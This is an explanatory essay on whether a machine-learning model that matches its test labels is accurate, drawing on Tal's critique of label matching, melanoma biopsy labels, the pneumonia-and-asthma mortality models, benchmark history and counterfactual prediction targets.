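# Whether matching its test labels makes a machine-learning model accurate

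## What test labels are and what it means to match them

Supervised machine learning uses past cases with recorded answers to build a program that predicts the answers for new cases. Each past case pairs an input, such as a photograph of a mole, with a label, the recorded answer, such as "malignant" or "benign". Developers use most of these cases for training, in which an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit the labels. They hold back the rest, the test set, to check the model on inputs that played no part in training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

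Developers usually call a model accurate to the extent that its outputs on the test set agree with the labels. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, the philosopher Eran Tal (2023) named this the label-matching conception of accuracy and argued that it overstates how well models predict what their users want to know. One of Tal's examples, skin cancer, shows what a label is. A dermatologist wants to know the risk that a lesion is cancerous, and a model estimates that risk from a photograph. The labels come from biopsies. A doctor removes tissue, a pathologist examines it under a microscope, and someone enters the diagnosis in a database.

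### Counting matches

If Y is the label on a photograph and Ŷ is the model's output, accuracy is P(Ŷ = Y), the probability that the two agree on a case drawn at random from the population. Nobody can observe that probability, so developers estimate it by counting matches on test data. If the outputs match the labels on 920 of 1,000 test images, the estimated accuracy is 92% and the error rate is 8%. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, call this quantity "label alignment".

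Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when the count is a sound estimate. They distinguish the empirical error of a model f, which is its average error on the n test cases,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

from the expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], its average over the whole population. In the simplest case ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The first approximates the second under three conditions: the test data are independent of the model (so nobody has trained on them), the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. On 1,000 images, sampling error alone leaves the 92% with a margin of about 1.7 points either way at 95% confidence; on 100 images the margin is over 5 points.

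All three conditions concern pairs of inputs and labels, so a test can meet them even if every label records the wrong thing. Freiesleben and Zezulka require further assumptions for claims that go beyond these pairs, and they discuss those assumptions as part of construct validity. The term comes from psychological testing and means the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what it is supposed to measure.

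Plain accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare. *The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) describes 401,059 images of skin lesions from seven dermatology centres, of which 393 are labelled malignant, 400,552 benign and 114 indeterminate. A program that outputs "benign" for every image matches 99.9% of those labels but finds no cancer. Developers therefore also report sensitivity, the share of lesions labelled malignant that the model flags, and specificity, the share of lesions labelled benign that it clears. The "benign" program has 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity.

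Many models output a risk score instead of a yes-or-no answer, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a lesion counts as suspicious. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as that cut-off changes. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen lesion labelled malignant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lesion labelled benign, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

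These metrics are all computed from the model's outputs and the labels. Correcting a wrong label changes the figures, but until someone does, the actual condition of the patient's skin can't change them. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) applies this point to a related task, telling plasma cells from other cells in bone marrow smears to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It concludes that a test accuracy of 94% is real information but does not mean that the outputs correspond to clinical reality 94% of the time.

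The *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning*, a standard reference work, defines accuracy in its entry *Accuracy* (2011) as the degree to which a model's predictions "match the reality being modeled". It then writes this as the probability that the prediction equals Y, and estimates that probability from test data whose labels, "Y values", are known. Y therefore stands first for reality and then for a label. Treating the two as the same is nearly harmless with photographs of handwritten digits, but with biopsies there are several steps between the reality and the label, and the dispute over label matching is about whether one may skip them.

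### From the target variable to the database entry

Tal describes these steps as a chain of operationalizations, which are observable stand-ins for variables that nobody can observe directly. The chain starts with the target variable, the quantity that a model's users want it to predict, as they define it. In the skin cancer case, Tal takes this to be the occurrence of cancer, and hence the diagnosis a patient would have received if diagnostic practice were equally reliable for everyone. The second level is the intended label, the biopsy verdict that the example would carry if hospitals collected the data without error from a representative sample. The third is the actual label, the verdict that a particular pathologist reached on a particular slide. The last is the recorded data, the entry in the database.

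Error can enter at each link. Data acquisition errors, such as missing, garbled or duplicate records, arise between the pathologist's verdict and the database entry. Kurtansky and colleagues had to deal with many of these. Their software had extracted images of knuckles, bellybuttons and tattoos as if they were lesions, and reviewers removed these by hand. The team attached a biopsy verdict to an image only if the biopsy took place within three months of the photograph, and they discarded lesions that a clinician had marked as biopsied but for which they found no report. Sometimes a clinician had placed a marker imprecisely, so one lesion appeared twice, once with its pathology report and once as an ordinary mole assumed to be benign.

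Tal places label bias one link up, between intended and actual labels. For example, a test may miss disease that is present, or the sample may be lopsided. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists re-read slides from 792 suspicious lesions removed at German hospitals. The panel disagreed with the local pathologist in 118 cases, or 14.9%. In 53 of these, the local pathologist had diagnosed invasive melanoma and the panel did not. The local label was not necessarily wrong every time, since the panel worked without the special stains and preoperative images that hospital pathologists can sometimes consult.

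Most of the lesions labeled benign in SLICE-3D were never examined by a pathologist. A dermatologist saw each one during a full-body examination and was not concerned enough to biopsy it. Kurtansky and colleagues defend the assumption that these lesions are benign by arguing that the vast majority of lesions are harmless and that doctors biopsy the worrying ones. That seems reasonable for nearly all of the images, though any cancer the dermatologist overlooked would be labeled benign.

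Tal locates target specification bias in the top link, between the target variable and the intended label. This bias is a difference between what an error-free label records and what the user wants to know, so it would remain even if pathologists and clerks made no mistakes. Tal separates it from the cruder problem of a proxy label, which records a different kind of property from the target, as when the cost of a patient's care stands in for the severity of the illness. A developer can often fix the proxy problem by choosing a better label.

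Sources use these terms differently enough to cause confusion. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the recorded Y itself the "target variable", though it warns that a poor choice of Y "cannot be ironed out with additional data". *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses "label bias" for cases in which a proxy differs systematically from the thing of interest, which happens higher up the chain in Tal's scheme. In medicine, the procedure that produces the labels is usually called the "gold standard" or "reference standard". According to *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists*, "ground truth" often serves as a surrogate for a gold standard that is too costly to establish, and developers assume it is correct.

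### Reliable, representative and valid

People who vouch for a set of labels may mean that the labels are reliable, representative or valid. Labels are reliable if labelling the same items again gives the same answers. They are representative if the labelled sample resembles the population on which the model will be used. They are valid if they measure the target variable.

Pathologists' diagnoses of skin biopsies are much more reliable for some kinds of lesion than for others. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) had American pathologists read the same slides twice, at least eight months apart, without telling them the slides were the same. The pathologists repeated their first diagnosis 76.7% of the time for lesions they had put in the most benign class, 82.6% for the most advanced melanomas, and 35.2% for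 moderately atypical moles. The study deliberately included many hard cases. Elmore and colleagues estimate that, at the mix found in ordinary practice, a panel of experienced pathologists would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses. Haggenmüller and colleagues found that agreement between pathologists also varied with the kind of lesion. All eight agreed on 53.5% of lesions and a majority agreed on 90.9%, but Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.70 overall to 0.43 for melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper skin.

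Whether a sample is representative always depends on the population it is meant to represent. The German lesions came from consecutive patients at eight university hospitals, so they are a good sample of the lesions examined at such hospitals. But only one of the 792 came from a patient with the darkest of the six standard skin types, which makes them a poor sample for many other places.

Even if the pathologists always agreed and the sample mirrored the clinic exactly, their verdicts might not be valid labels, because validity depends on the target. Some tissue meets the pathological definition of cancer but would never cause symptoms or death. Cancerworld's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* connects this with the lack of any true gold standard for the diagnosis. *Melan-Dx*, a paper on software for pathologists, cites an estimate that 49.7% of the melanomas diagnosed in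 white men in 2018, and 64.6% of those in white women, were overdiagnosed. The verdicts are valid if the dermatologist only wants to know which lesions a pathologist would call melanoma. But if the dermatologist wants to know which lesions would harm the patient, the verdicts would count a great many harmless ones as positive, and adding more slides from the same clinics would repeat the pattern.

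Pathologists' definition of melanoma has also shifted. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* reports that researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital re-read twenty-year-old cases without knowing the original diagnoses. They classed about a third of the moles once called atypical or dysplastic as melanoma. Pathologists in either period could therefore have agreed perfectly with one another and still disagreed with those in the other period.

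Tal's own example is that Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage of disease, so early lesions from Black patients may be scarce in the data. Biopsy can then be a reliable test, and the dataset can accurately reflect diagnostic practice, even though diagnostic practice misrepresents who has skin cancer. The evidence is narrower than the claim, since the study Tal cites concerns mycosis fungoides, a rare lymphoma of the skin, and not melanoma. The same gap could also be called a failure of representativeness if the relevant population is everyone with a lesion, instead of everyone whom doctors biopsied. Overdiagnosis is a clearer example because no change in the sampling would remove it.

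### The label-matching conception

The view under dispute is the label-matching conception. As Tal states it, a model is "predictively accurate to the extent that its predictions match the labels", provided that the dataset is representative and its makers obtained the labels reliably. Because of this condition, a defender of the view can accept everything above about disagreement among pathologists and badly drawn samples, and reply that such labels need to be fixed before anyone scores a model against them.

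Tal says that measures of accuracy which express this view "strictly track" the labels, meaning that measured accuracy rises with the probability of a match and reaches 100% if and only if the model reproduces every test label. This description fits plain accuracy exactly and the other metrics more loosely. A program that always outputs "benign" can match nearly all the labels and still have an AUC of 0.5, and a model can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every case. But sensitivity and specificity both reach 100% only when the model matches every label, and an AUC of 1 requires a cut-off that separates the two labels without error.

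Treating a match with test labels as accuracy assumes that the labels in a reliable and representative dataset are unbiased operationalizations of the target variable. In the running example, this means that the probability of a positive biopsy tracks the risk of skin cancer. As evidence that researchers accept this premise, Tal cites the metrics they chose in five medical papers, on subjects from COVID-19 to organ transplants in children. That is thin support for a claim about what much of a field believes, since a researcher can report an AUC without believing that it captures everything about accuracy. Tal's claim is harder to dispute as a description of what the reported numbers measure.

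The question is whether a model that reproduces reliable, representative labels is accurate for that reason. Those who score models by their labels say it is, because labels are the record of the world against which anyone can check a prediction. Tal disagrees, because accuracy is closeness to the target variable as its users define it. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, doubt that any one standard could settle the question, because people construct every ground truth and each is reliable only in a given context.

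## The case for scoring models by their labels

Tal infers the label-matching conception of accuracy from how researchers report their results. Hardly anyone defends it by name, so the case for it draws on people who were mostly arguing about something else. The linguist Mark Liberman and the statistician David Donoho credit shared test sets with decades of progress in speech recognition and other fields. Learning theorists define accuracy as the rate at which a model's predictions match the labels, and prove how well a test set estimates that rate. The British data protection regulator uses nearly the same definition but distinguishes it from the word's legal meaning. Hardt defends benchmarks while conceding that their scores do not carry over from one dataset to the next.

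### The common task framework

In the 1960s, American researchers in machine translation and speech recognition had no agreed way to tell whether a new system was better than the last one. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's (2010) obituary of a speech recognition pioneer, describes the consequences. John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired a committee whose 1966 report led the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later, Pierce published a letter claiming that speech recognition attracted money through glamour and deceit. He also criticized the field's methods, complaining that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything from it that the next researcher could use. Pierce called such work "an experience, not an experiment". Computer vision had similar troubles.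 Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer.

Fred Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, and his group there compared algorithms on the same training and test data, using a metric fixed in advance that a computer could calculate. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted this method for a new speech recognition programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. He had research groups compete with one another, as well as comparing their algorithms. In DARPA's machine translation programme, the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepared the hidden test data and acted as referee. The combination of shared data, hidden answers and an automatic score became known as the common task framework.

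According to Liberman, DARPA initially wanted mainly to persuade sceptics that it would not pay for glamour and deceit again. Many researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel back in kindergarten. But it let officials who knew no phonetics see whether error rates were falling, and newcomers could start work without first collecting recordings. The scores also showed gradual progress, which justified steady funding for decades before there was a successful product. Liberman believes that speech recognition and machine translation became workable through a great many small improvements, without any major breakthrough. Researchers could have detected few of those improvements without a shared test.

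Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the recent rapid progress of machine learning to shared data, shared code and public challenges, and thinks that some other technique could have succeeded in place of deep learning if researchers had put the same effort into it. As evidence, Donoho points out that challenges had already brought face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human-level performance with older techniques. But Donoho also describes thousands of highly paid hires and billions of dollars' worth of computing, so the effect of the challenges is hard to separate from that of money.

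This history is good evidence that people who try to raise a match rate can end up with useful systems, but weaker evidence that the match rate is the same thing as accuracy. In speech recognition, the label is a transcript and users want the words that someone said, so the two are very close. In translation, the reference is only one of many acceptable translations. Systems improved there too, even though a perfect match with the reference was never quite what anybody wanted.

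### What the statistics guarantee

The other part of the defence is mathematical: anyone can calculate the margin of error on a test score. The margin of 1.7 points given earlier for a score of 92% on 1,000 images relies on an approximation that uses the score itself. Hoeffding's inequality gives a more cautious margin that holds whatever the true error rate is. For a model f that developers fixed before drawing n independent test cases,

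P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²),

where R̂(f) and R(f) are the empirical and expected error, as before, and ε is the margin. For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 examples this is √(3.689 / 20,000), or 0.0136, so the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. A model that matches 92% of the labels in such a test would be expected to match between 90.6% and 93.4% of them in the population. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

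Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, stress that a guarantee of this kind applies before anyone draws the sample. The 95% describes how often the procedure works. The sample actually drawn may still be unrepresentative, and the developer cannot tell from the score if it is.

The guarantee also depends on the conditions set out earlier, so the bound no longer applies if the distribution changes once the model is in use. Grote and colleagues conclude that developers can use a test set only once, because adjusting the model after seeing its score lets the test data influence the choice of model.

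Testing many models causes little trouble if teams submit them all before anyone sees a result. With a thousand teams, the 40 in the formula becomes 40,000, and the margin that covers all the models at once rises only from 1.4 to 2.3 points. Problems arise when teams see their scores and try again. DARPA partly protected against this by hiding the answers, but later researchers largely gave up that protection. Hardt notes that machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians prescribed locking them in a vault. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of frogs, trucks and other things.

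Even when every condition holds, the labels still differ from the target variable. If a model disagrees with the labels in 8% of cases, and the labels differ from the target in 15%, the model's error rate on the target could be anywhere from 7% to 23%. It is 7% if the model is right every time it disagrees with a label, and 23% if the model repeats every wrong label and makes its own mistakes elsewhere. A test set of a million cases would cut the sampling margin to 0.14 points but would not narrow this range.

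### A count that anyone can check

Tal considers simplicity the main advantage of the label-matching conception. Given a good dataset, an evaluator can score a model by counting matches, without knowing any dermatology or pathology. This matters because developers have an interest in the result. If their model loses on a fixed test set, they can't easily argue that it was right in some deeper sense. They could argue this more easily if accuracy meant closeness to whatever users want to know, since users may disagree about that or may never have specified it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes benchmarks as the only mechanism that moderates an otherwise "anything goes" approach to research.

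The obvious reply is that people used their expertise to choose the test's labels and metric before any counting started. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that plain accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, which is a judgement about risk. An invented example shows how much can depend on that judgement. Of 1,000 lesions, 50 are labelled malignant.

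| | Missed melanomas | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if one miss equals ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 40 | 95% | 140 |
| Model B | 30 | 10 | 96% | 310 |

Model B has higher accuracy than Model A, even though it misses 30 of the 50 melanomas and Model A misses only 10. Someone with no medical training could check every number in the table and still not know which model a clinic should use.

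Defenders can answer that organisers should consult experts about the labels and the metric, announce both, and then refuse to change them. This seems right, and it is roughly what Jelinek and Wayne did. However, it supports fixing the rules in advance, and organisers could also fix a rule that scored models against an agreed estimate of the target variable. Such a rule would be harder to agree on and would probably leave more to argue about. That is a practical reason to count label matches instead, and a fairly strong one where developers have a lot to gain from a good score.

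### Tasks in which the label is the target

For some questions, the label seems to be exactly what the model is meant to predict. If a website's operators want to predict whether a user will click on a link, their log records whether the user clicked. If a forecaster wants to predict the thermometer reading at a weather station at noon tomorrow, the label is that reading. Unless the records are faulty, a model that matches these labels is accurate in any sense that the people using it could care about.

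Tal's position leaves some room for such cases, because Tal holds only that the target in most applications is a latent variable, meaning one that nobody can observe directly. It is harder to say how common the exceptions are. A farmer who consults the forecast may want to know whether there will be frost in a field several miles from the station, and the station's reading is a stand-in for that. The website may care about clicks only as a sign that users are satisfied.

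A site usually predicts clicks in order to decide which links to show, so it needs to know whether a user would click on each link if it appeared. The log shows whether users clicked only for the links that did appear, in the positions where they appeared. Anyone who uses a prediction to choose between actions has the same problem, because they need to know what would happen under each action and the records cover only the actions that people took. Someone who only wants to anticipate events doesn't have this problem. A hospital manager planning next week's staffing wants to know how many beds will be occupied under the care the hospital gives, and the admission records are the right labels for that.

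This suggests that whether matching the labels is the same as being right about the target depends on the question, not on the stakes. Tal concedes that label matching may be sufficient for some low-stakes decisions, such as retail recommendations. But a retailer recommends products in order to change what people buy, so label and target can differ there too, and Tal's point must be that the errors do little harm. Staffing a ward has high stakes, yet label and target coincide. Whether matching the labels is *enough* may still depend on the stakes.

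### "Accuracy" as a technical term

Another defence is that the two sides of the dispute are using "accuracy" in different senses. Machine learning researchers use it as a technical term for how often a model matches its test labels, much as physicists use "work" for force times distance. Grote and colleagues define it that way. On this view, whether the labels suit a given purpose is a separate question for the doctors, managers or regulators who know the purpose.

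Regulators have adopted part of this division of labour. ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office that is now under review, reserves "accuracy" for the legal duty to keep personal data correct and uses "statistical accuracy" for how closely a system's predictions match the correct labels in the test data. The European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, which would probably include a melanoma detector. In early 2022, the Irish civil liberties group ICCL objected that the draft Act relied on accuracy metrics, which can make a dangerous diagnostic tool look good. When the European Commission later asked for technical standards, it similarly explained that "accuracy" in this context means a system's ability to perform its intended task and should not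 be confused with statistical accuracy.

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer the most careful version of the division, though they don't present it as a defence of label matching. They ask researchers making any claim beyond expected error to state the claim, list the assumptions needed to infer it from the score, gather evidence for and against those assumptions, and narrow the claim to fit the evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a model finds melanomas that would harm patients. This assumes that a pathologist's diagnosis tracks harm. The estimates of overdiagnosis count against that assumption, so the developer would have to claim only that the model agrees with pathologists.

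If everyone proceeded like this, there would be little left to dispute with Tal, who accepts match rates for internal checks such as detecting overfitting (when a model fits its training data closely but does worse on new cases). Tal objects to presenting the match rate to decision makers as the conclusive measure of accuracy. Doctors learn the word "accurate" from medical measurement, Tal argues, where a blood test with a systematic error is inaccurate however closely its readings match those of another test with the same error. Tal concludes that doctors who hear that a model is 92% accurate will take the figure to be about their patients. Tal cites no survey of how doctors read such figures, but the claim is plausible, and the ICO has a similar concern about labels that record only what a group of people thought, such as whether a post is offensive. It warns that readers may mistake agreement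 with the average labeller for objective truth.

The division of labour also requires a specialist to check whether the labels suit the purpose. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that most companies that place a high-risk system on the European market may assess its compliance with the Act themselves. They must document and justify their metrics, but the technical standards will probably focus on procedure and leave the difficult choices to the companies. The specialist may therefore work for the company that reported the score. Melanoma detectors are likely to be an exception because, as medical devices, they would need an assessment by an outside body.

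The defence is sound as a point about language. A field may define its terms as it likes, and "92% accurate" is a true statement if readers know the definition. But the defence makes label matching count as accuracy only by convention, and a convention doesn't determine whether a model is right about what its users want to know.

### Operationalism

Operationalism would remove the gap between label and target. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people apply it. On this view, length is defined by how people measure it, and there is no further fact about length that the measurement could get wrong. Likewise, a skin lesion is malignant if the biopsy procedure classifies it as malignant. The target variable and the intended label are then the same thing, so a model that matches the intended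 labels is accurate by definition.

Bridgman accepted that if operations define a concept, two different sets of operations define two concepts, and strictly speaking each should have its own name. Length measured by laying rods end to end is then a different concept from length calculated from light signals. In the German study of suspicious lesions, the local pathologists and the expert panel sometimes disagreed. An operationalist who counts these as two procedures must say that neither was mistaken, because they were measuring different properties. A model could then be highly accurate about local-pathologist melanoma and less accurate about panel melanoma, and it would make no sense to ask which figure measured how well it detects melanoma.

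That position is awkward for people who score models by labels, because they also try to improve the labels. Developers pay for a second reading or a panel because they think it will get closer to the truth about the lesion. A strict operationalist can recognise a clerical error, since the clerk failed to follow the procedure. But if the pathologists followed the procedure correctly and it missed a cancer, the operationalist can't call the label wrong, because they define cancer by the procedure's result.

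A milder version avoids some of this by choosing one procedure as the definition and treating all others as attempts to agree with it. From 1889 to 1960 the metre was defined as the length of a metal bar kept near Paris, so it made no sense then to ask whether the bar, under the specified conditions, was really a metre long. Such conventions work well when everyone who uses the word accepts them and nothing else depends on it. A profession could similarly define melanoma as whatever a panel judges to be melanoma. Patients would still want to know whether the lesion was going to harm them, and the definition would not answer that.

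### Rankings instead of scores

Hardt's defence of benchmarks is narrower than the others and concedes more. Hardt accepts nearly all the usual criticisms, including that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, but argues that the scores were never the valuable part. Model rankings replicate from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, although accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with their order on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reports that correcting wrong labels left rankings on benchmarks unchanged.

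This explains how DARPA's method could succeed even though no one had settled what the scores meant. A researcher choosing between two algorithms needs to know which is better, and if faulty labels lower both scores about equally, the comparison may still be right. A hospital choosing between two melanoma detectors could also use a ranking. But a hospital deciding whether to use either of them needs to know how many melanomas each would miss, which a ranking doesn't show.

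Hardt also doubts that rankings will stay stable. Large language models train on huge amounts of web text, so some may have trained on material that resembles the test, and a weaker model can rank higher because it saw more of that material. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Many current benchmarks also combine scores from a wide range of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the leading ones.

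## The case for measuring accuracy against what users want to know

Suppose a hospital wants a model to help decide which pneumonia patients can safely be treated at home. Its doctors need to know how likely each patient is to die if treated at home, but the hospital's records only show how patients fared in hospital. Tal bases the case against label matching on examples like this. Tal's standard of accuracy is closeness to the target variable. It comes from metrology, the science of measurement, in which even the best atomic clocks count as slightly inaccurate.

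Tal's argument has four steps:

1. People who use a model to make decisions typically want to predict a variable defined with other causes held equal, such as a patient's risk of death if all patients received the same care.
2. Labels record what happened while those other causes were at work.
3. The labels therefore differ systematically from the target variable, even if nobody made a mistake in collecting them.
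4. A match rate compares the model only with the labels, so it overstates the model's accuracy for these users.

The difference in step 3 is called target specification bias. A target like the one in step 1 is counterfactual because it refers to conditions that did not hold for everyone in the data.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Tal's main example comes from a 1990s project in which Pittsburgh researchers tried to identify pneumonia patients who did not need to be in hospital. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. The label was whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days. The team trained eight models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The results looked excellent. For nearly every model,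 no more than two patients died among the tenth of the test group that it rated safest, about 435 people.

One of the methods produced rules that a doctor could read. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give as an example the rule that a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level is at low risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recall that on one of the project's datasets the program also learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This made no medical sense, but the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

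The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. The team assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what else might need fixing. They therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing its weight.

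Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same 14,199 patients. It had an AUC of about 0.86 and again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who Caruana and colleagues suspect also received earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers on the original project had not noticed these last two patterns. A readable model only helps if someone looks at a pattern and finds it implausible.

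Tal attributes a score of 0.86 to a neural network that predicted deaths. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that score for a network trained on different patients to predict a broader outcome that included severe complications. The error barely affects the argument, since the 2015 model scored about the same on deaths alone.

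More data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. The hospitals would have kept sending patients with asthma to intensive care, so each new batch of records would have shown that these patients tended to survive. The estimate of their risk would have become more precise, but it would still have been their risk when treated in intensive care. The researchers already had data from 78 hospitals, and in an experiment their neural networks improved little with more than about 3,000 training cases.

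The researchers distinguished the label from the target, however. Cooper and colleagues (1997) stated their assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that any model trained on these data had "in reality" learned to predict death among inpatients. The case is therefore good evidence that label and target can differ, but not that researchers overlook the difference. The data also can't show how large the difference is, because nobody in the dataset was treated at home. The claim that patients with asthma would do much worse there rests on medical knowledge.

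### What decision makers want to know

Step 1 is a claim about what people want, and Tal supports it by considering what a treatment decision requires, not by surveying doctors. Like the website choosing which links to show, a doctor choosing between treatments needs to know what would happen under each. Medical researchers had made this point long before Tal. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, trace it to a 1987 remark that "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action". They describe the output of an ordinary prediction model as a risk "under current care", meaning the care that patients in the data received.

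British family doctors use QRISK3, which estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, to help decide who should start taking statins. Its developers did not account for people in the data who began taking statins during those ten years. Someone may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took statins, which is a bad reason not to prescribe them.

Adding treatment to the model's inputs does not solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, it predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. The likely reason is that doctors prescribe the drug to people with a history of high blood pressure, and the model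 does not include that history. It would be a mistake for the woman to stop taking the drug because of the lower prediction.

Step 1 is therefore plausible for decisions about treatment, but Tal's description of the target is incomplete. In the pneumonia case, Tal defines the target as the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care, but doesn't specify what that care would be. The figures below are invented.

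| | Patients | Care received | Deaths per 100 with that care | Deaths per 100 if treated at home | Deaths per 100 if all had intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 100 | Intensive care | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Without asthma | 900 | Ordinary ward | 8 | 10 | 6 |

A model that gives patients with asthma a 5% risk of dying and everyone else an 8% risk agrees with the records. If the hospital uses it to choose 100 patients to send home, it will send the ones with asthma, and 20 of them will die instead of 5. If it sent home 100 of the others, 10 would die instead of 8. The model therefore ranks the two groups in the wrong order for treatment at home. The order would be right if everyone got intensive care, so knowing that all patients get the same care isn't enough to tell which order is correct.

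"All other things being equal" defines a target only once someone says what the other things are. Elsewhere Tal allows for several counterfactual targets, one for each treatment being considered, and van Geloven and colleagues ask developers to name the decision and the treatments in advance. With that addition, step 1 holds for treatment decisions, but not for every decision, as the earlier example of a manager staffing a ward shows.

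### From the records to an overstated score

Step 2 is nearly true by definition. Each patient receives one course of treatment, and the record shows only what followed that treatment. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) observe that, for decisions in general, labelled data lack the outcome that would have followed a different choice. They use the name "target variable bias" for both the resulting problems and measurement error.

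Randomised trials are a partial exception. If chance decides who goes home and who stays in hospital, the death rate among those sent home is a fair estimate of the risk at home for everyone in the trial. Perfectly collected labels from such an experiment therefore need not differ from a counterfactual target. Van Geloven and colleagues call randomised trials the only source of data for which purely predictive methods are enough, though many trials are small and admit only certain patients. Cooper and colleagues (1997) ruled out a pneumonia trial as unethical because it would have sent some severely ill people home. Most data come from records of ordinary practice, and Tal's claim is about those records.

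Even for those records, step 3 also assumes that the other causes vary with the patients' features and make a real difference to the outcome. If intensive care had done nothing for patients with asthma, their death rate would have been the same without it. Tal accepts that the discrepancy is sometimes negligible. Its size has to be investigated separately for each application.

Step 4 does not strictly follow either. A model that disagrees with the labels might be closer to the target than they are, in which case the match rate would understate its accuracy. However, developers usually train a model on the same kind of labels they test it on. The model then tends to learn the labels' systematic difference from the target, and reproducing that difference raises its score. The match rate is therefore likely to overstate the model's accuracy.

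### Late diagnosis of skin cancer

Tal applies the same argument to diagnosis. A patient's age, sex, race and medical history affect which tests doctors offer, how soon they offer them and how well the tests work. Tal gives the example of late diagnosis in Black patients. A doctor deciding whether to refer someone for a biopsy wants to know what a prompt and reliable test would find, but the records contain only what doctors found when they eventually tested. If an untested early cancer is labelled "benign", a model that also calls it benign will match the label.

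This version is weaker than the pneumonia case, partly because the study behind it concerns a rare lymphoma. It is also weaker because a missed cancer is in the skin whether or not a doctor looks for it, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up could reveal it, whereas nobody can observe how a patient who went to intensive care would have fared at home. Tal's own account of label bias includes tests that fail to detect disease that is present, so a missed cancer seems to count as label bias too.

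The example shows that target specification bias, if the term applies here, can result from unequal treatment. In the pneumonia case, it arose because doctors did their job well. Tal argues that correcting for either cause would make decisions fairer as well as more accurate.

### Why better labels would not remove the bias

The labels in a dataset like the pneumonia project's can have several other problems, most with a fairly obvious remedy.

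| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recording error | A clerk enters a death as a discharge | Check the entries |
| Label bias | A patient moves to another hospital, dies there and counts as a survivor | Follow patients after they leave |
| Proxy label | The cost of the stay stands in for how ill the patient was | Choose a label for illness |
| Target specification bias | A patient with asthma survives because of intensive care | Find out what the care did |

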